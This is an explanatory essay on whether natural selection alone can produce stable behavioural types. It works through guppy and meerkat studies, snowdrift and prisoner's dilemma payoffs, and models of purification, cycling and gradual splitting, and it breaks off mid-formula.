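# Can Selection Alone Produce Stable Personality Differences? Behavioural Types in Evolutionary Games

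## Behavioural types and the evolutionary puzzle they pose

In many species, individuals differ in how they behave and keep those differences over time or across situations. Biologists call such a consistent way of behaving a behavioural type, or more loosely a personality. Early theory dealt mostly with boldness and aggression. Cooperativeness received less attention and is in some ways harder to explain, since a cooperative act disadvantages the animal that performs it and benefits another.

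The Trinidadian guppy, a small river fish, is an example. When a predator appears, some guppies leave the shoal and swim towards it to assess the danger. Going together lowers the risk, but a fish that hangs back still learns from the inspectors, so each fish is tempted to let others go. Brask, Croft and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of non-kin cooperation*, tested just over a thousand wild guppies from eight populations. Each fish swam alone in a tank with a refuge at one end and a predator behind a transparent barrier at the other. A mirror along the side gave it an apparent companion exactly as cooperative as itself. The researchers scored each fish's cooperativeness by its average distance from the refuge over five minutes, and repeated the trial a day later. In seven of the eight populations, fish that ventured far out on one day tended to do so on the other. The pattern was clearer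 in females than in males.

One day is a short interval, and a fish that was merely bold would also score well. Still, the fish's mirror scores correlated with their scores beside live partners, and biologists have found similar differences in many species.

Behavioural types are hard to reconcile with a simple view of natural selection. If one level of predator inspection leads to more surviving offspring than any other, fish with that level should multiply until the whole population behaves alike. If the best level instead depends on hunger, the partner or the predator, a fish that adjusts to circumstances should do better than one that sticks to a habit. Neither case leads to a population in which individuals consistently respond differently to the same situation. *Personality variation in a marine snail and heterogeneous selection in natural populations* (2025) recounts that biologists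 at first expected behaviour to be highly flexible, and says that the persistence of individual differences remains "something of an evolutionary puzzle". Flexibility may have disadvantages or be imperfect, which would explain why animals are somewhat rigid, but not why their habits differ.

### Cooperation as a game

Evolutionary game theory is the usual tool for studying behaviour whose success depends on what others do. A strategy is a rule for behaving, such as "always inspect" or "inspect if the partner does". Its payoff is what an individual gains by using it in an encounter. Fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring, and the models assume that higher payoffs bring higher fitness.

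In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by a larger amount b. A player therefore gets c more by defecting, whatever the partner does. If both players maximise their own payoff, both defect and get nothing, although each would have received b − c if both had cooperated.

The snowdrift game is named for two drivers stuck behind a drift. Clearing the road is worth b to each driver and takes labour worth c, with b greater than c, and two drivers who shovel together split the labour. If the other driver stays in the car, a driver gains b − c by shovelling and nothing by sitting. If the other driver shovels, a driver gets b by sitting and only b − c/2 by helping. Each driver therefore does best by cooperating when the other defects and defecting when the other cooperates. Predator inspection could be either game, depending on whether the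 information is worth the risk to a fish that goes alone.

A public goods game has more than two players. Each can pay into a pot, which is multiplied by a fixed factor and shared equally among all players. With four players and a factor of two, a player gets back half a coin for each coin they pay in. Each contribution therefore benefits the group, but a player earns more by letting others contribute.

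In such games, a strategy's success often changes with how common it is, which is called frequency dependence. Under negative frequency dependence, a strategy does better the rarer it is. Cooperation in the snowdrift game is an example, because a lone shoveller among sitters earns b − c while nearly everyone else earns nothing. An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is one that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. "Always defect" is an ESS in the prisoner's dilemma. The ESS in the snowdrift game is instead a mixed strategy, in which each individual chooses randomly between shovelling and sitting with fixed probabilities.

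Replicator dynamics describe how a population gets to such a point. A strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. For a share x of cooperators and a share 1 − x of defectors, this gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(payoff of cooperators − payoff of defectors).

In a prisoner's dilemma with random partners the last bracket always equals −c, so cooperation declines towards zero from any starting mixture.

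### Repeatability and heritability

Repeatability is the proportion of the variation in a behaviour that comes from lasting differences between individuals, calculated as the between-individual variance divided by the total variance. Suppose the long-run average inspection distances of the guppies in a pool have a variance of 30 cm², and each fish's single trials vary around its own average with a variance of 70 cm². The repeatability is then 30/100, or 0.3. If a fish swam 10 cm further out than the pool's average on Monday, the best guess is that it will swim 3 cm further out than that average on Tuesday.

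Brask and colleagues estimated the two variances by comparing how much scores varied among fish with how much they varied between each fish's two trials. With two trials per fish, repeatability is (F − 1)/(F + 1), where F is the ratio of the among-fish variation to the between-trial variation. In one population under heavy predation, F was 2.48, which gives a repeatability of 0.43, the highest of the eight populations. The lowest was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. Such modest values are normal, because less than half of the behavioural variation within animal populations lies between individuals, according to *Phylogenetic meta-analysis reveals system-specific behavioural type–behavioural predictability correlations* (2023).

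Large differences on a single occasion can therefore mislead. *When cooperation begets cooperation* reports that among meerkats, mongooses that share the care of their group's young, one or two non-breeding helpers may do up to 80 per cent of a group's babysitting. Yet *Contributions of genetic and non-genetic sources to variation in cooperative behaviour* (Houslay, Nielsen and Clutton-Brock, 2021), which used records of more than 1,800 wild meerkats, found a long-term repeatability of only 0.08 for babysitting and 0.10 for feeding pups. How much a helper does varies with its age, sex and rank and the number of other helpers. *Consistent individual differences in cooperative behaviour in meerkats* (English, Nakagawa and Clutton-Brock, 2010) had reported higher values for the same population. Houslay and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to group effects, which the earlier analysis had not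 separated out. A meerkat in a small group babysits more, litter after litter, because there are few others to do it, and without a correction this looks like a personality difference.

Heritability is the share of the total variance due to additive genetic differences, which are differences whose effects add up gene by gene and make offspring resemble their parents. In the guppy example, if 12 of the 30 units of between-individual variance were additive genetic, heritability would be 0.12 and repeatability still 0.3. The other 18 units could come from early food, a mother's condition or any other influence with a lasting effect. Repeatability includes all these sources of variation, so biologists often treat it as an informal upper limit on heritability, as the glossary of *Exploiting animal personality to reduce chronic stress in captive fish populations* (2022) explains. For the meerkats,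 heritability was 0.05 for both babysitting and feeding pups, so genes accounted for half or more of the lasting differences but very little of the total variation.

### What an explanation has to deliver

An evolutionary account of behavioural types has to explain how differences arise in a population whose members start out nearly alike. It also has to explain why the types coexist when one could drive out the others, and why each individual consistently keeps its type when it could switch.

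An account can easily succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. Suppose a snowdrift game settles at 60 per cent cooperation. The population may consist of 60 per cent lifelong cooperators and 40 per cent lifelong defectors, or of identical individuals who each cooperate 60 per cent of the time. Only the first population has behavioural types. Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, pointed out that some theoretical frameworks treat the two as equivalent, although natural selection distinguishes them in subtle ways.

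Many theorists have started instead from state, meaning any feature of an individual, such as size, reserves or experience, that changes how its actions affect its fitness. If large animals are safer from predators than small ones, they do better by being bolder. Dingemanse and Wolf (2010), in *Recent models for adaptive personality differences*, observe that this leaves unexplained why individuals differ in state to begin with and why those differences last. Several of the models in their review do not address how the differences arise. In one by Richard McElreath and Pontus Strimling, large animals always forage, small ones never do and those in between respond to signs of danger, but the model does not explain where the differences in size come from or what keeps them stable.

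In 1998 David Sloan Wilson provided a conceptual framework for adaptive differences within single populations. *The behavioural ecology of personality*, by Sasha Dall, Alasdair Houston and John McNamara, addressed the problem of consistency in 2004. As Dingemanse and Wolf summarise it, their argument concerns the hawk–dove game, in which two animals contest a resource and each either escalates (hawk) or gives way (dove). When injury reduces fitness more than the resource increases it, selection brings every animal to the same mixed strategy. Animals then gain nothing by watching others fight, because all opponents are alike. But if individuals vary enough in how often they escalate, an onlooker benefits because it can give way to a likely hawk and escalate against a likely dove.

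Once such onlookers are common, an animal that sometimes yields and sometimes fights does badly. If it has a reputation for yielding, rivals will escalate, and fighting back occasionally leads to serious injuries, so it does best to yield every time. Rivals back off from an animal with a reputation for fighting, so it does best to fight every time. This argument explains consistency without relying on differences in size or strength. It explains less well how behavioural differences arise, since it begins from a population that already varies.

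A behavioural type can be stable without being genetic. *Adaptation across the Lifespan* describes an experiment in which Freund and colleagues raised genetically identical mice together in one large, varied cage. Small chance differences in how the mice explored were self-sustaining and grew until the animals differed in their habits and measurably in their brains. Mothers can have similar effects. In *Future Directions for Personality Research*, Wilson, Guenther and colleagues (2019) cite evidence that wild guinea pigs living in an unstable social group during pregnancy and nursing had less aggressive and more anxious sons than mothers in stable groups. Selection might therefore produce several inherited types, or a single genotype whose carriers develop differently.

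### Whether "personality" adds anything

Beekman and Jordan (2017), in *Does the field of animal personality provide any new insights for behavioral ecology?*, conclude that it does not. They argue that behavioural ecologists already studied individual variation through game theory, foraging theory and life-history theory, and that research on personality borrowed these tools and relabelled the results. They also object to the labels. "Boldness" usually stands for a speed or a distance (the guppies' cooperativeness score is also a distance from a refuge), and two "correlated behaviours" may be one quantity measured twice. A more serious objection is that if any correlation between an animal's behaviour on different occasions counts as personality, no data could ever show that personality is absent.

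Their model of good practice is work on the white-throated sparrow, which has a white-striped and a tan-striped form. White-striped males are aggressive and seek extra matings, while tan-striped males guard their mates and care for the young. Each form mostly pairs with the other, and the two have equal reproductive success. The difference between them is based on a supergene, a cluster of genes inherited together. Calling the white-striped males bold would add nothing to this explanation. A published comment titled *Animal personalities: An empty placeholder feigning understanding* supports the same view.

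Others defended the field. Sih (2017), in *Insights for behavioral ecology from behavioral syndromes*, recalled the typical experiment of fifteen years earlier, which compared six groups of ten fish that smelled or saw a predator with six groups of ten different fish that did not. Because each fish was tested only once, researchers could not notice whether the same individuals were bold each time, or ask why an animal stays bold where boldness harms it. Bell (2017), in *There is no special sauce*, replied that the term implies no hidden psychology, because researchers measure the same individuals repeatedly and divide up the variance. Bell also thought that Beekman and Jordan had missed why heritable variation is so interesting. Selection usually removes it, the known mechanisms for keeping it work only under rather restrictive conditions, and convincing evidence for any of them in the wild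 is rare. Wilson and colleagues later wrote that behavioural ecologists had often treated variation as the raw material of selection, while researchers in the newer field ask whether it is also a product of selection.

Beekman and Jordan have a fair case about vocabulary. But their charge that the idea is untestable fails for repeatability, which can be zero and, within statistical error, was zero in one of the eight guppy populations. They also concede the most important point, that earlier models of individual variation did not separate differences among individuals from variation within them. Even the sparrows are not fully explained, although the supergene accounts for their consistency. The two forms' equal success can explain why they coexist only if the form that becomes rarer does better whenever their proportions shift. Neither the supergene nor equal success explains how two forms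 arose from one.

### What "selection alone" means

Beekman and Jordan begin their article with Darwin's remark that "unless profitable variations do occur, natural selection can do nothing." Taken literally, this means that selection alone cannot produce behavioural types. The same is true in the replicator equation, where a strategy whose share of the population is zero stays at zero. New strategies have to come from something else, ultimately mutation.

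Suppose that everyone in a population follows nearly the same strategy, individuals do not already differ in state, and the environment has no external fluctuations. The useful question is whether selection, given little more than small, undirected variations, can turn them into distinct types, keep those types together in the population, and make individuals stick to them.

Several familiar explanations of individual differences fall outside this definition. *Specialised minds* lists four reasons why genetic differences may exist in a population. The variants may hardly affect reproduction and so drift at random. Harmful mutations may arise too often for selection to remove them all (mutation–selection balance). A beneficial variant may be too recent to have spread to everyone. Finally, balancing selection may favour different variants under different conditions. Selection itself maintains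 the variants only in this last case, and only some forms of balancing selection fit the definition. Negative frequency dependence can arise from the game the animals play with one another, but selection that changes from year to year or place to place requires a varying environment.

An explanation that relies on differences in state can also count as selection alone if behaviour creates those differences. An animal that has practised one way of feeding becomes better at it, which makes the same choice more worthwhile next time. Such positive feedback can turn trivial accidents into lasting habits, and Dingemanse and Wolf mention a model of risk-taking in which differences emerge even though all individuals begin with equal prospects. An explanation that needs some animals to be born larger or better fed than others does not count. The hawk–dove argument of Dall, Houston and McNamara is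 a borderline case. It needs no differences in state, but it does need enough variation in aggressiveness to make watching others worthwhile, and a few rare mutants might not provide it.

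## How strategies coexist in simple games without making individuals differ

In the snowdrift game, negative frequency dependence maintains both cooperation and defection in the population, and the payoffs determine their proportions. But these are proportions of acts, and very different sets of individuals can produce the same proportion of cooperative acts.

### A snowdrift game worked out

Let a clear road be worth 3 to each driver and let the digging cost 2. Two drivers who dig together each get 3 − 1 = 2. The full payoffs to a driver are:

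| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Driver cooperates | 2 | 1 |
| Driver defects | 3 | 0 |

If partners meet at random and a share x of the population cooperates, then

payoff of cooperators = 2x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + x

payoff of defectors = 3x + 0(1 − x) = 3x.

When one individual in ten cooperates, cooperators earn 1.1 and defectors 0.3. When nine in ten cooperate, cooperators earn 1.9 and defectors 2.7. Each strategy does better while it is rare, and the two earn the same when 1 + x = 3x, which gives x = 1/2. The replicator equation becomes

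dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

The last bracket is positive when less than half the population cooperates and negative when more than half does, so any population that contains both strategies moves towards 50 per cent cooperation. For other values of b and c, the equilibrium share of cooperators is (b − c)/(b − c/2). If c were 1 instead of 2, 80 per cent would cooperate.

Selection does not lead to the best outcome for the population. Individuals earn 1.5 on average at equilibrium, but each would earn 2 if all cooperated. A population of cooperators is unstable because a lone defector would earn 3.

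The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has no such balance. In the simple version with a fixed cost c, cooperators always earn c less than defectors. In other versions the gap varies with x but never closes. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, uses a notation that makes this easy to see. Mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, a lone cooperator gets u, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 1 + v. The payoff of cooperators minus that of defectors is then

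(1 − x)u − xv.

In a prisoner's dilemma, u is negative and v is positive, so cooperators do worse at every x. In a snowdrift game, both are positive, and the difference changes sign at x = u/(u + v). Dividing the payoffs in the table by 2 gives u = v = 1/2.

### One average, many populations

Several quite different populations satisfy the condition that half of all acts are cooperative:

| Population | Cooperative acts | Average payoff | Repeatability of cooperation |
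|---|---|---|---|
| Half always cooperate, half always defect | 50% | 1.5 | 1 |
| Half cooperate three times in four, half one time in four | 50% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Everyone cooperates half the time | 50% | 1.5 | 0 |

The payoffs are equal because a random partner cooperates with probability one half in all three populations. Against such a partner, cooperating earns 1.5 on average and so does defecting, and therefore any mixture of the two earns 1.5 as well. Even the pairs look alike: in a quarter of them both drivers dig, in half of them one digs, and in a quarter neither does. Only an observer who marked individuals and watched them more than once could tell the populations apart. (The repeatability of 0.25 follows from the definition. The variance of a fifty-fifty act is 0.25, and individual averages of 0.75 and 0.25 have a variance of 0.0625.)

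Other games have the same property. *The Hawk–Dove Game*, a textbook note, analyses a version of the contest over a resource in which every strategy earns exactly 1/4 against opponents who escalate half the time. *When honesty and cheating pay off* describes the same property in a signalling game where weak animals may pretend to be strong. Either a fixed proportion of weak animals always cheat, or every weak animal cheats with a probability equal to that proportion.

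All strategies do equally well against fifty-fifty mixers, but the mixture is still an ESS because a deviant strategy falls behind once it becomes common enough to meet its own kind. A mixer earns 0.5 on average against a lifelong defector, for example, while a defector earns nothing against another defector. More generally, against a strategy that cooperates with probability p, a mixer earns 2(p − 1/2)² more than that strategy earns against itself.

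That argument covers only one deviant at a time. If lifelong cooperators and lifelong defectors enter in equal numbers, average cooperation stays at one half and both types earn the same payoff, so selection removes neither. Selection in this idealised game maintains the population's average level of cooperation, but it does not affect whether that average comes from individuals who mix or from pure types. A mutation that turns mixers into pure types without shifting the average is therefore neutral and spreads only by chance.

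For this reason, the behavioural types in a model can easily come from the modeller's assumptions rather than from selection. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* recounts how mathematical biologists, from the late 1970s, compared ESS predictions with explicit genetic models. They began with an asexual population of two genotypes, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. With the payoffs above, such a population settles at half cooperators and half defectors. The model cannot test whether selection favours two personalities over one flexible strategy, because it includes no genotype that can mix cooperation and defection.

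A genetically uniform population can still contain behavioural types. If every driver inherited the rule "toss a coin once, early in life, and then always cooperate or always defect", individuals would differ completely and permanently, with a repeatability of 1 and a heritability of 0, and they would still earn 1.5 each. This rule does no better or worse in the game than tossing a coin at every encounter.

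Partners who meet repeatedly can also take turns cooperating. In the game above, two drivers who alternate digging each get an average payoff of (1 + 3)/2 = 2, the same as if they always shared the work. In many other snowdrift games, alternation gives a higher average payoff than joint cooperation. When Nowak simulated repeated games with such payoffs among players who remembered the last two rounds, populations generally evolved turn-taking, so each player cooperated half the time.

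When players remembered only one round, some of these populations evolved a habit that Nowak calls "hold". After a round in which one partner cooperated and the other defected, each repeats its move. One partner may then cooperate for a long time while the other keeps defecting, although both follow the same strategy. An observer who watched only this pair would record two types. But the difference exists only within that relationship, and either player could take the other role with a new partner.

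### Where selection does distinguish mixers from pure types

The equivalence is exact only if the population is infinite, partners meet at random and conditions never change. Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith examined what happens when these conditions are not met, using increasingly complex models that ranged from fluctuating selection to a hawk–dove game in a finite population. They concluded that the ESS framework has important limitations as a guide to how complex behaviour evolves.

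In a finite population, no individual can be its own partner. *Evolutionary stability for large populations* (Neill, 2004) showed that this can let a mutant invade a population that would resist invasion under standard theory. Suppose 99 fifty-fifty mixers and one lifelong defector all play the snowdrift game against everyone else. The defector meets only mixers and averages 1.5. Each mixer meets 98 other mixers and the defector, and averages about 1.49, so the defector leaves slightly more offspring.

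By Neill's formula, a defector's advantage over the mixers disappears once there are three defectors, whether the population is a hundred or a million. A lifelong cooperator cannot invade at all, because it gives its partners more than it earns itself. So the effect produces only a handful of defectors among many mixers, not two established types. Neill's analysis also leaves out random drift, which could easily eliminate three individuals. The defectors' survival matters mainly if another mutant arrives that does well alongside them, since the two can then displace the original strategy together.

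Tarnita, Antal and Nowak (2009), in *Mutation–selection equilibrium in games with mixed strategies*, included both drift and mutation. In their model, each mutant receives a random mixing probability between 0 and 1, and the game only weakly affects reproduction. They calculated each strategy's average abundance over a very long time. In the hawk–dove game, the mixed ESS is always more abundant than the average strategy, though not always the most abundant. For instance, with a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 5, the ESS is to escalate 40 per cent of the time, but in a population of ten with one mutation per generation, the most abundant strategy escalates 35 per cent of the time.

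For the snowdrift game in the table, their formula gives a peak in abundance at exactly 50 per cent cooperation, whatever the mutation rate. Strategies that cooperate between about 21 and 79 per cent of the time are more abundant than average, while lifelong cooperators and lifelong defectors are the least abundant. The differences are slight because selection is weak. These are long-run averages, so they don't measure which strategies are present together. When mutations are rare, the whole population uses a single strategy nearly all the time, and the pure strategies' share of the average comes from periods when everyone always cooperated or everyone always defected.

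Orzack and Hines (2005), in *The Evolution of Strategy Variation*, are less confident that mixers prevail. They found that finite population size has effects both for and against a uniform population of mixers, and that these effects are equally large. In their simulations, a single ESS evolved much less often than earlier work had reported, and the outcome depended on population size, the type of competition and the initial strategies. A real population could therefore contain several types because of its history, without selection having favoured types over mixing. This does not contradict Tarnita and colleagues, whose populations receive a constant supply of every possible mixer.

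Population structure has a clearer effect. Suppose a fifth of each driver's encounters are with close relatives who carry the same strategy, and the rest are with random members of the population. Cooperators then earn 0.2 × 2 + 0.8(1 + x) and defectors earn 0.8 × 3x. Both earn 1.8 when x = 0.75. A rare mixer that cooperates three times in four earns 1.875 in that population, so it spreads.

The mixer gains in its encounters with relatives. In a population of pure types, the quarter that always defect get stuck whenever they meet a relative, whereas two related mixers both stay in the car only one time in sixteen. The same holds in every two-action game in which random pairing keeps both pure types in the population, because mismatched pairs in such games earn more in total than matched pairs do on average, so relatives benefit from not all behaving alike. Kinship of this sort favours individuals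 who vary their behaviour over families with fixed habits, provided that relatives do not also compete more intensely for the same places.

Fluctuating conditions also favour a mixture, but one produced by a single genotype. Suppose two kinds of year are equally common, and an animal leaves 3 offspring in the kind that suits it and 0.25 in the other. A lineage that produces only one type of animal multiplies by 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 over one year of each kind, and eventually dies out. A lineage that produces both types in equal numbers averages 1.625 offspring every year and multiplies by about 2.6 over the same two years. Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom (2008), in *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty*, distinguish this from a population made up of two pure genotypes, where selection within the population keeps changing the proportions and does not generally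 maximise the population's long-term growth.

Each animal in the model keeps the type it develops, so a fluctuating environment can produce lifelong differences without genetic ones. But these differences come from the environment's fluctuations and don't require the animals to play a game with one another.

### How tiny private differences settle the matter

In the idealised game, individuals have no reason to stick to one action. In *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli*, Cavailles, Kuzmics and Grube (2025) address this with purification, an idea from the game theorist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi assumed that each player's payoffs differ very slightly from everyone else's, in a way that only that player knows. Almost any mixed equilibrium then has a close counterpart in which nobody randomises.

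Suppose each driver in the snowdrift game gets a small private bonus θ from digging, spread evenly across drivers between −0.02 and 0.04. One driver may have a better shovel and another a sore back. A driver should dig if 1 − 2x + θ is positive, where x is the share of drivers who dig. Drivers with θ above some cut-off therefore always dig, and the others never do. A driver exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent, which puts the cut-off at θ ≈ 0.0097, with 50.5 per cent of drivers digging.

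The population therefore looks almost as it did before, but nearly every driver now strictly prefers one action. A driver with θ = 0.03 earns about 0.02 more per encounter by digging than by sitting, and would lose half of that gain by tossing a coin. The driver still seems to act at random to partners meeting it for the first time, because they do not know its θ.

Purification turns very small differences in bonus into opposite behaviour. A driver with a bonus of 0.009 never digs, while one with a bonus of 0.011 always does. All drivers can inherit the same rule, "dig if your bonus exceeds 0.0097", so this consistency does not require genetic differences in strategy. The weakness is that the incentive is so small, a gain of 0.01 or 0.02 on a payoff of 1.5, that chance could outweigh it in a small population.

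### Birds that respond and birds that do not

Cavailles and colleagues apply this idea to differences in responsiveness, or how much an animal adjusts its behaviour to changes around it. In their smallest example, three birds choose between two fishing places. The fixed place always holds 4 fish. The variable place holds 2 fish on poor days and 8 on good days, and birds at the same place share equally. One bird always goes to the fixed place, one always goes to the variable place, and the third checks the variable place first and feeds there only on good days. Each bird then gets 2 fish on a poor day and 4 on a good day, and none can gain by changing its habit.

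The general model has n animals. The fixed source holds n units of food, and the variable source holds λn units on poor days and ηn on good days, with λ smaller than η. An animal can find out what kind of day it is, which reduces its payoff very slightly. It has four strategies: always choose the fixed source, always choose the variable source, respond sensibly by going to the variable source only on good days, or respond perversely by going there only on poor days. The perverse strategy disappears at equilibrium.

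The proportions of the other three follow from two comparisons. Animals that always choose the fixed source differ from responsive ones only on good days, so if both strategies are to persist, the two sources must feed their visitors equally well on good days. Let a be the share of animals that never leave the fixed source. In a large population each of them gets 1/a on a good day, and everyone else gets η/(1 − a). These are equal when

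a = 1/(1 + η).

Animals that always choose the variable source differ from responsive ones only on poor days. If s is their share, each gets λ/s on a poor day and the rest get 1/(1 − s), which gives

s = λ/(1 + λ).

The remaining animals are responsive, and their share is (η − λ)/((1 + η)(1 + λ)). With λ = 0.5 and η = 2, as in the example of the three birds, each strategy makes up one third of the population.

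Responsiveness is subject to negative frequency dependence because responsive animals crowd one another. The next table gives the food per animal on good and poor days for different shares of responsive animals, with the others split equally between the two fixed habits:

| Share that responds | Always fixed source (good / poor) | Always variable source (good / poor) | Responsive (good / poor) |
|---|---|---|---|
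| Almost none | 2 / 2 | 4 / 1 | 4 / 2 |
| One third | 3 / 1.5 | 3 / 1.5 | 3 / 1.5 |
| One half | 4 / 1.33 | 2.67 / 2 | 2.67 / 1.33 |

A rare responsive animal feeds at whichever source is better. When half the population is responsive, these animals all go where food looks plentiful, so they always end up at the more crowded source.

Cavailles and colleagues proved that this equilibrium is the only symmetric one, that it is an ESS, and that it is stable under the replicator dynamics and many other kinds of adjustment. They also derived predictions that a field study could test. For example, raising η from 2 to 5 should halve the share that always uses the fixed source, from one third to one sixth, and raise the responsive share to one half. The share that always uses the variable source should not change. The frequency of good days should make no difference when acquiring information does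 not reduce payoffs, but it matters when the reduction is noticeable. If the reduction is large enough, nobody responds.

Less obviously, unreliable information should make more animals responsive, because some responsive animals go to the wrong place and more are then needed to even out the crowding. If each animal misjudges the day one time in ten, independently of the others, the responsive share rises from 33 to about 42 per cent. An error that misled all the animals at once would not have the same effect.

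The types in this model can also vary continuously instead of falling into three separate groups. When food at the variable source can take any value within a range, each animal needs a threshold above which it goes there, and at equilibrium the thresholds are spread continuously. If the amount varies between 0.5 and 2, a third of the animals always choose the variable source and another third always choose the other source, as before. The rest range from animals that switch at the first small improvement to those that switch only when the variable source has a lot of food. This gradual variation is closer to what biologists usually measure.

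So far the model explains only coexistence. The equilibrium of thirds could consist of three kinds of bird, or of identical birds that each choose one of the three strategies at random every morning. As Cavailles and colleagues point out, individuals could swap strategies daily without affecting anything, as long as the proportions stayed the same.

Small private differences remove this freedom. A bird that nests near the fixed source saves a little energy by going there, and one that assesses food quickly needs a little less time to gather information. Each bird then has a strict preference, and the proportions hardly change. But the preference lasts only as long as the difference that causes it. If birds' nest sites and alertness changed every day, each bird would still follow a pure strategy on any given day, but over a month they would look like mixers. If nest sites last for a season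 and alertness for a lifetime, a bird may change its preferred source from year to year but stay responsive or unresponsive all its life.

Intermediate cases are easy to construct. Cavailles and colleagues cite an average repeatability of 0.37 across many studies of animal behaviour, and suggest that lasting and momentary differences together could produce such values. For a choice between two equally common actions, repeatability would be 0.37 if individuals followed a lasting preference on about 61 per cent of days and chose at random on the others.

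The consistency in this model comes from outside the game. Selection explains why minute differences in nest site or ability can have large consequences for behaviour, but those differences must already exist and persist. Cavailles and colleagues allow them to be genetic, environmental or random. They also argue that some may be too small or too hidden to measure, which would explain why studies find only a weak link between an animal's state and its personality. They may be right, but this makes the explanation hard to refute, because failing to find the relevant difference would be only weak evidence against it. Their predictions about the proportions of each strategy are a better test, although a population in which every individual mixes strategies would fit them equally well.

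### Coexistence and cycling

A population can also contain different strategies while one is replacing another. In the snowdrift game, the proportions of the strategies return to the same point after a disturbance. In other games, each strategy creates the conditions for its own replacement, so the population cycles through them.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the best-known case. Suppose partners meet for 100 rounds, and a player who cooperates loses 2 points and gives the partner 3. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat players get 100 points each, whereas a defector gets 3 from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards. A single tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 2 points in each partnership, but tit-for-tat players do better than defectors and spread once they make up just over 2 per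 cent of the population.

Unconditional cooperators can then enter the population. They also earn 100 among tit-for-tat players, so selection does not act against them and their numbers drift. A defector earns 300 against each of them. Once they make up about a third of a cooperative population, a rare defector earns more than everyone else, and cooperation begins to collapse.

Nowak found such swings in large simulations in which players could respond to recent rounds in any way and with any probability. When the cost of cooperating was 95 per cent of the benefit, populations alternated between long periods of cooperation and long periods of defection. Cooperation usually ended because drift had made the reciprocators too lenient. Defection ended when mutation produced enough players resembling tit-for-tat. But in populations of 1,000 under strong selection, a fairly high mutation rate (0.5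 to 5 per cent per player per generation) kept cooperation going nearly all the time. Mutation kept the cooperative strategies varied, which slowed the drift towards unconditional cooperation.

Reciprocators and unconditional cooperators act alike while everyone cooperates and differ only when somebody defects, so a cooperative population containing both varies in strategy but hardly at all in behaviour. Testing how individuals react to a defecting partner could reveal the variation, but observing ordinary encounters would mostly miss it. New mutations maintain this variation more than any advantage of rarity does.

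Suzuki and Arita (2024), in *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, found similar swings when personalities were inherited. Each of their 30 agents had a short English description of its character, which a language model, Llama 2, translated into a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Over 15 runs of 1,000 generations, cooperation averaged 31 per cent, and cooperative and selfish descriptions repeatedly displaced one another. In one run, cooperation reached about 75 per cent near generation 850 and fell to 15 per cent by generation 900. This is an early result from small populations. The language model also produced the mutations and was told to make descriptions either more cooperative or more selfish, so both kinds kept recurring partly because of the set-up. Consistency was also assumed, since each description always led to the same strategy.

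Voluntary public goods games cycle for a different reason. Suppose players in groups of up to four each choose whether to pay one coin into a pot, which is tripled and shared equally among those taking part. Anyone may instead stay out and earn a guaranteed half coin. If all four take part, a player gets back only three quarters of each coin it pays in, so defectors, who take part without paying, earn more than cooperators. When nearly everyone defects, the pot is usually empty and staying out earns more. When most players stay out, the few groups that form tend to be pairs, and a player in a pair gets back one and a half coins for each coin it pays in. Cooperation becomes profitable again, groups grow, and defectors return.

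Each strategy thus beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock–paper–scissors. *The roles of plasticity versus dominance in maintaining polymorphism in mating strategies* describes animal species in which three mating strategies can be related in this way, and notes that the strategies' frequencies may hold steady or oscillate. In the replicator equations for the voluntary game, the shares of the three strategies cycle indefinitely.

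A biologist who sampled a cycling population once could find an even mixture of strategies or almost complete uniformity, depending on the generation. The biologist would need samples from many generations to distinguish a cycle from a stable balance. Even those samples would not reveal whether the individuals in any one generation had fixed habits, because a population's average behaviour can also cycle when every individual mixes strategies and the inherited probabilities of using each one change.

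## Models of gradual evolution in which a uniform population splits

The two-strategy snowdrift game starts with shovellers and sitters already in the population and only determines their proportions. But effort usually comes in degrees, since a driver can dig for two minutes or for twenty. Suppose that everyone at first digs for about the same time and mutations change this time only slightly. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2004), in *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*, showed that such a population can split into individuals who invest heavily and individuals who invest very little, instead of settling on a moderate effort.

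Their model is the continuous snowdrift game. Two partners invest amounts x and y. Both receive a benefit B that depends on the total, and each bears the cost C of its own investment, so the partner who invests x gets

B(x + y) − C(x).

EvoLudo, Hauert's online collection of evolutionary simulations, gives yeast as an example. Yeast cells secrete an enzyme that breaks down sucrose into sugars they can absorb. Neighbouring cells can absorb the sugars too, but a cell surrounded by non-producers still has to make some enzyme or starve. The model requires that individuals benefit from their own investment in this way. In a continuous prisoner's dilemma, the benefit depends only on the partner's investment, so an individual can raise its payoff only by investing less, and investment declines to zero.

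### Following a rare mutant

Doebeli and colleagues analysed the game with adaptive dynamics, a method for following a trait as it evolves through small mutations. In its basic form, the method assumes a very large asexual population and mutations so rare that each one spreads or dies out before the next arises.

Suppose that the residents of a population all invest x and a single mutant invests y. Nearly all the mutant's partners are residents, so it earns B(x + y) − C(y), while residents earn B(2x) − C(x). The mutant's payoff minus a resident's is its invasion fitness. The mutant spreads if this is positive and disappears if it is negative.

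A mutant that invests slightly more than the residents gains if the extra benefit exceeds the extra cost. The selection gradient measures this difference per unit of extra investment:

D(x) = B′(2x) − C′(x).

When D(x) is positive, slightly more generous mutants replace the residents, and repeated replacements raise the population's investment. When D(x) is negative, investment falls. Evolution in small steps can stop only where D(x) is zero or where investment reaches a limit.

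Hauert, in *Evolutionary Dynamics* (2007), illustrates splitting with the functions

B(z) = −1.4z² + 6z and C(x) = −1.6x² + 4.56x,

where investment can range from 0 to 1. Both curves rise and gradually flatten. The gradient is

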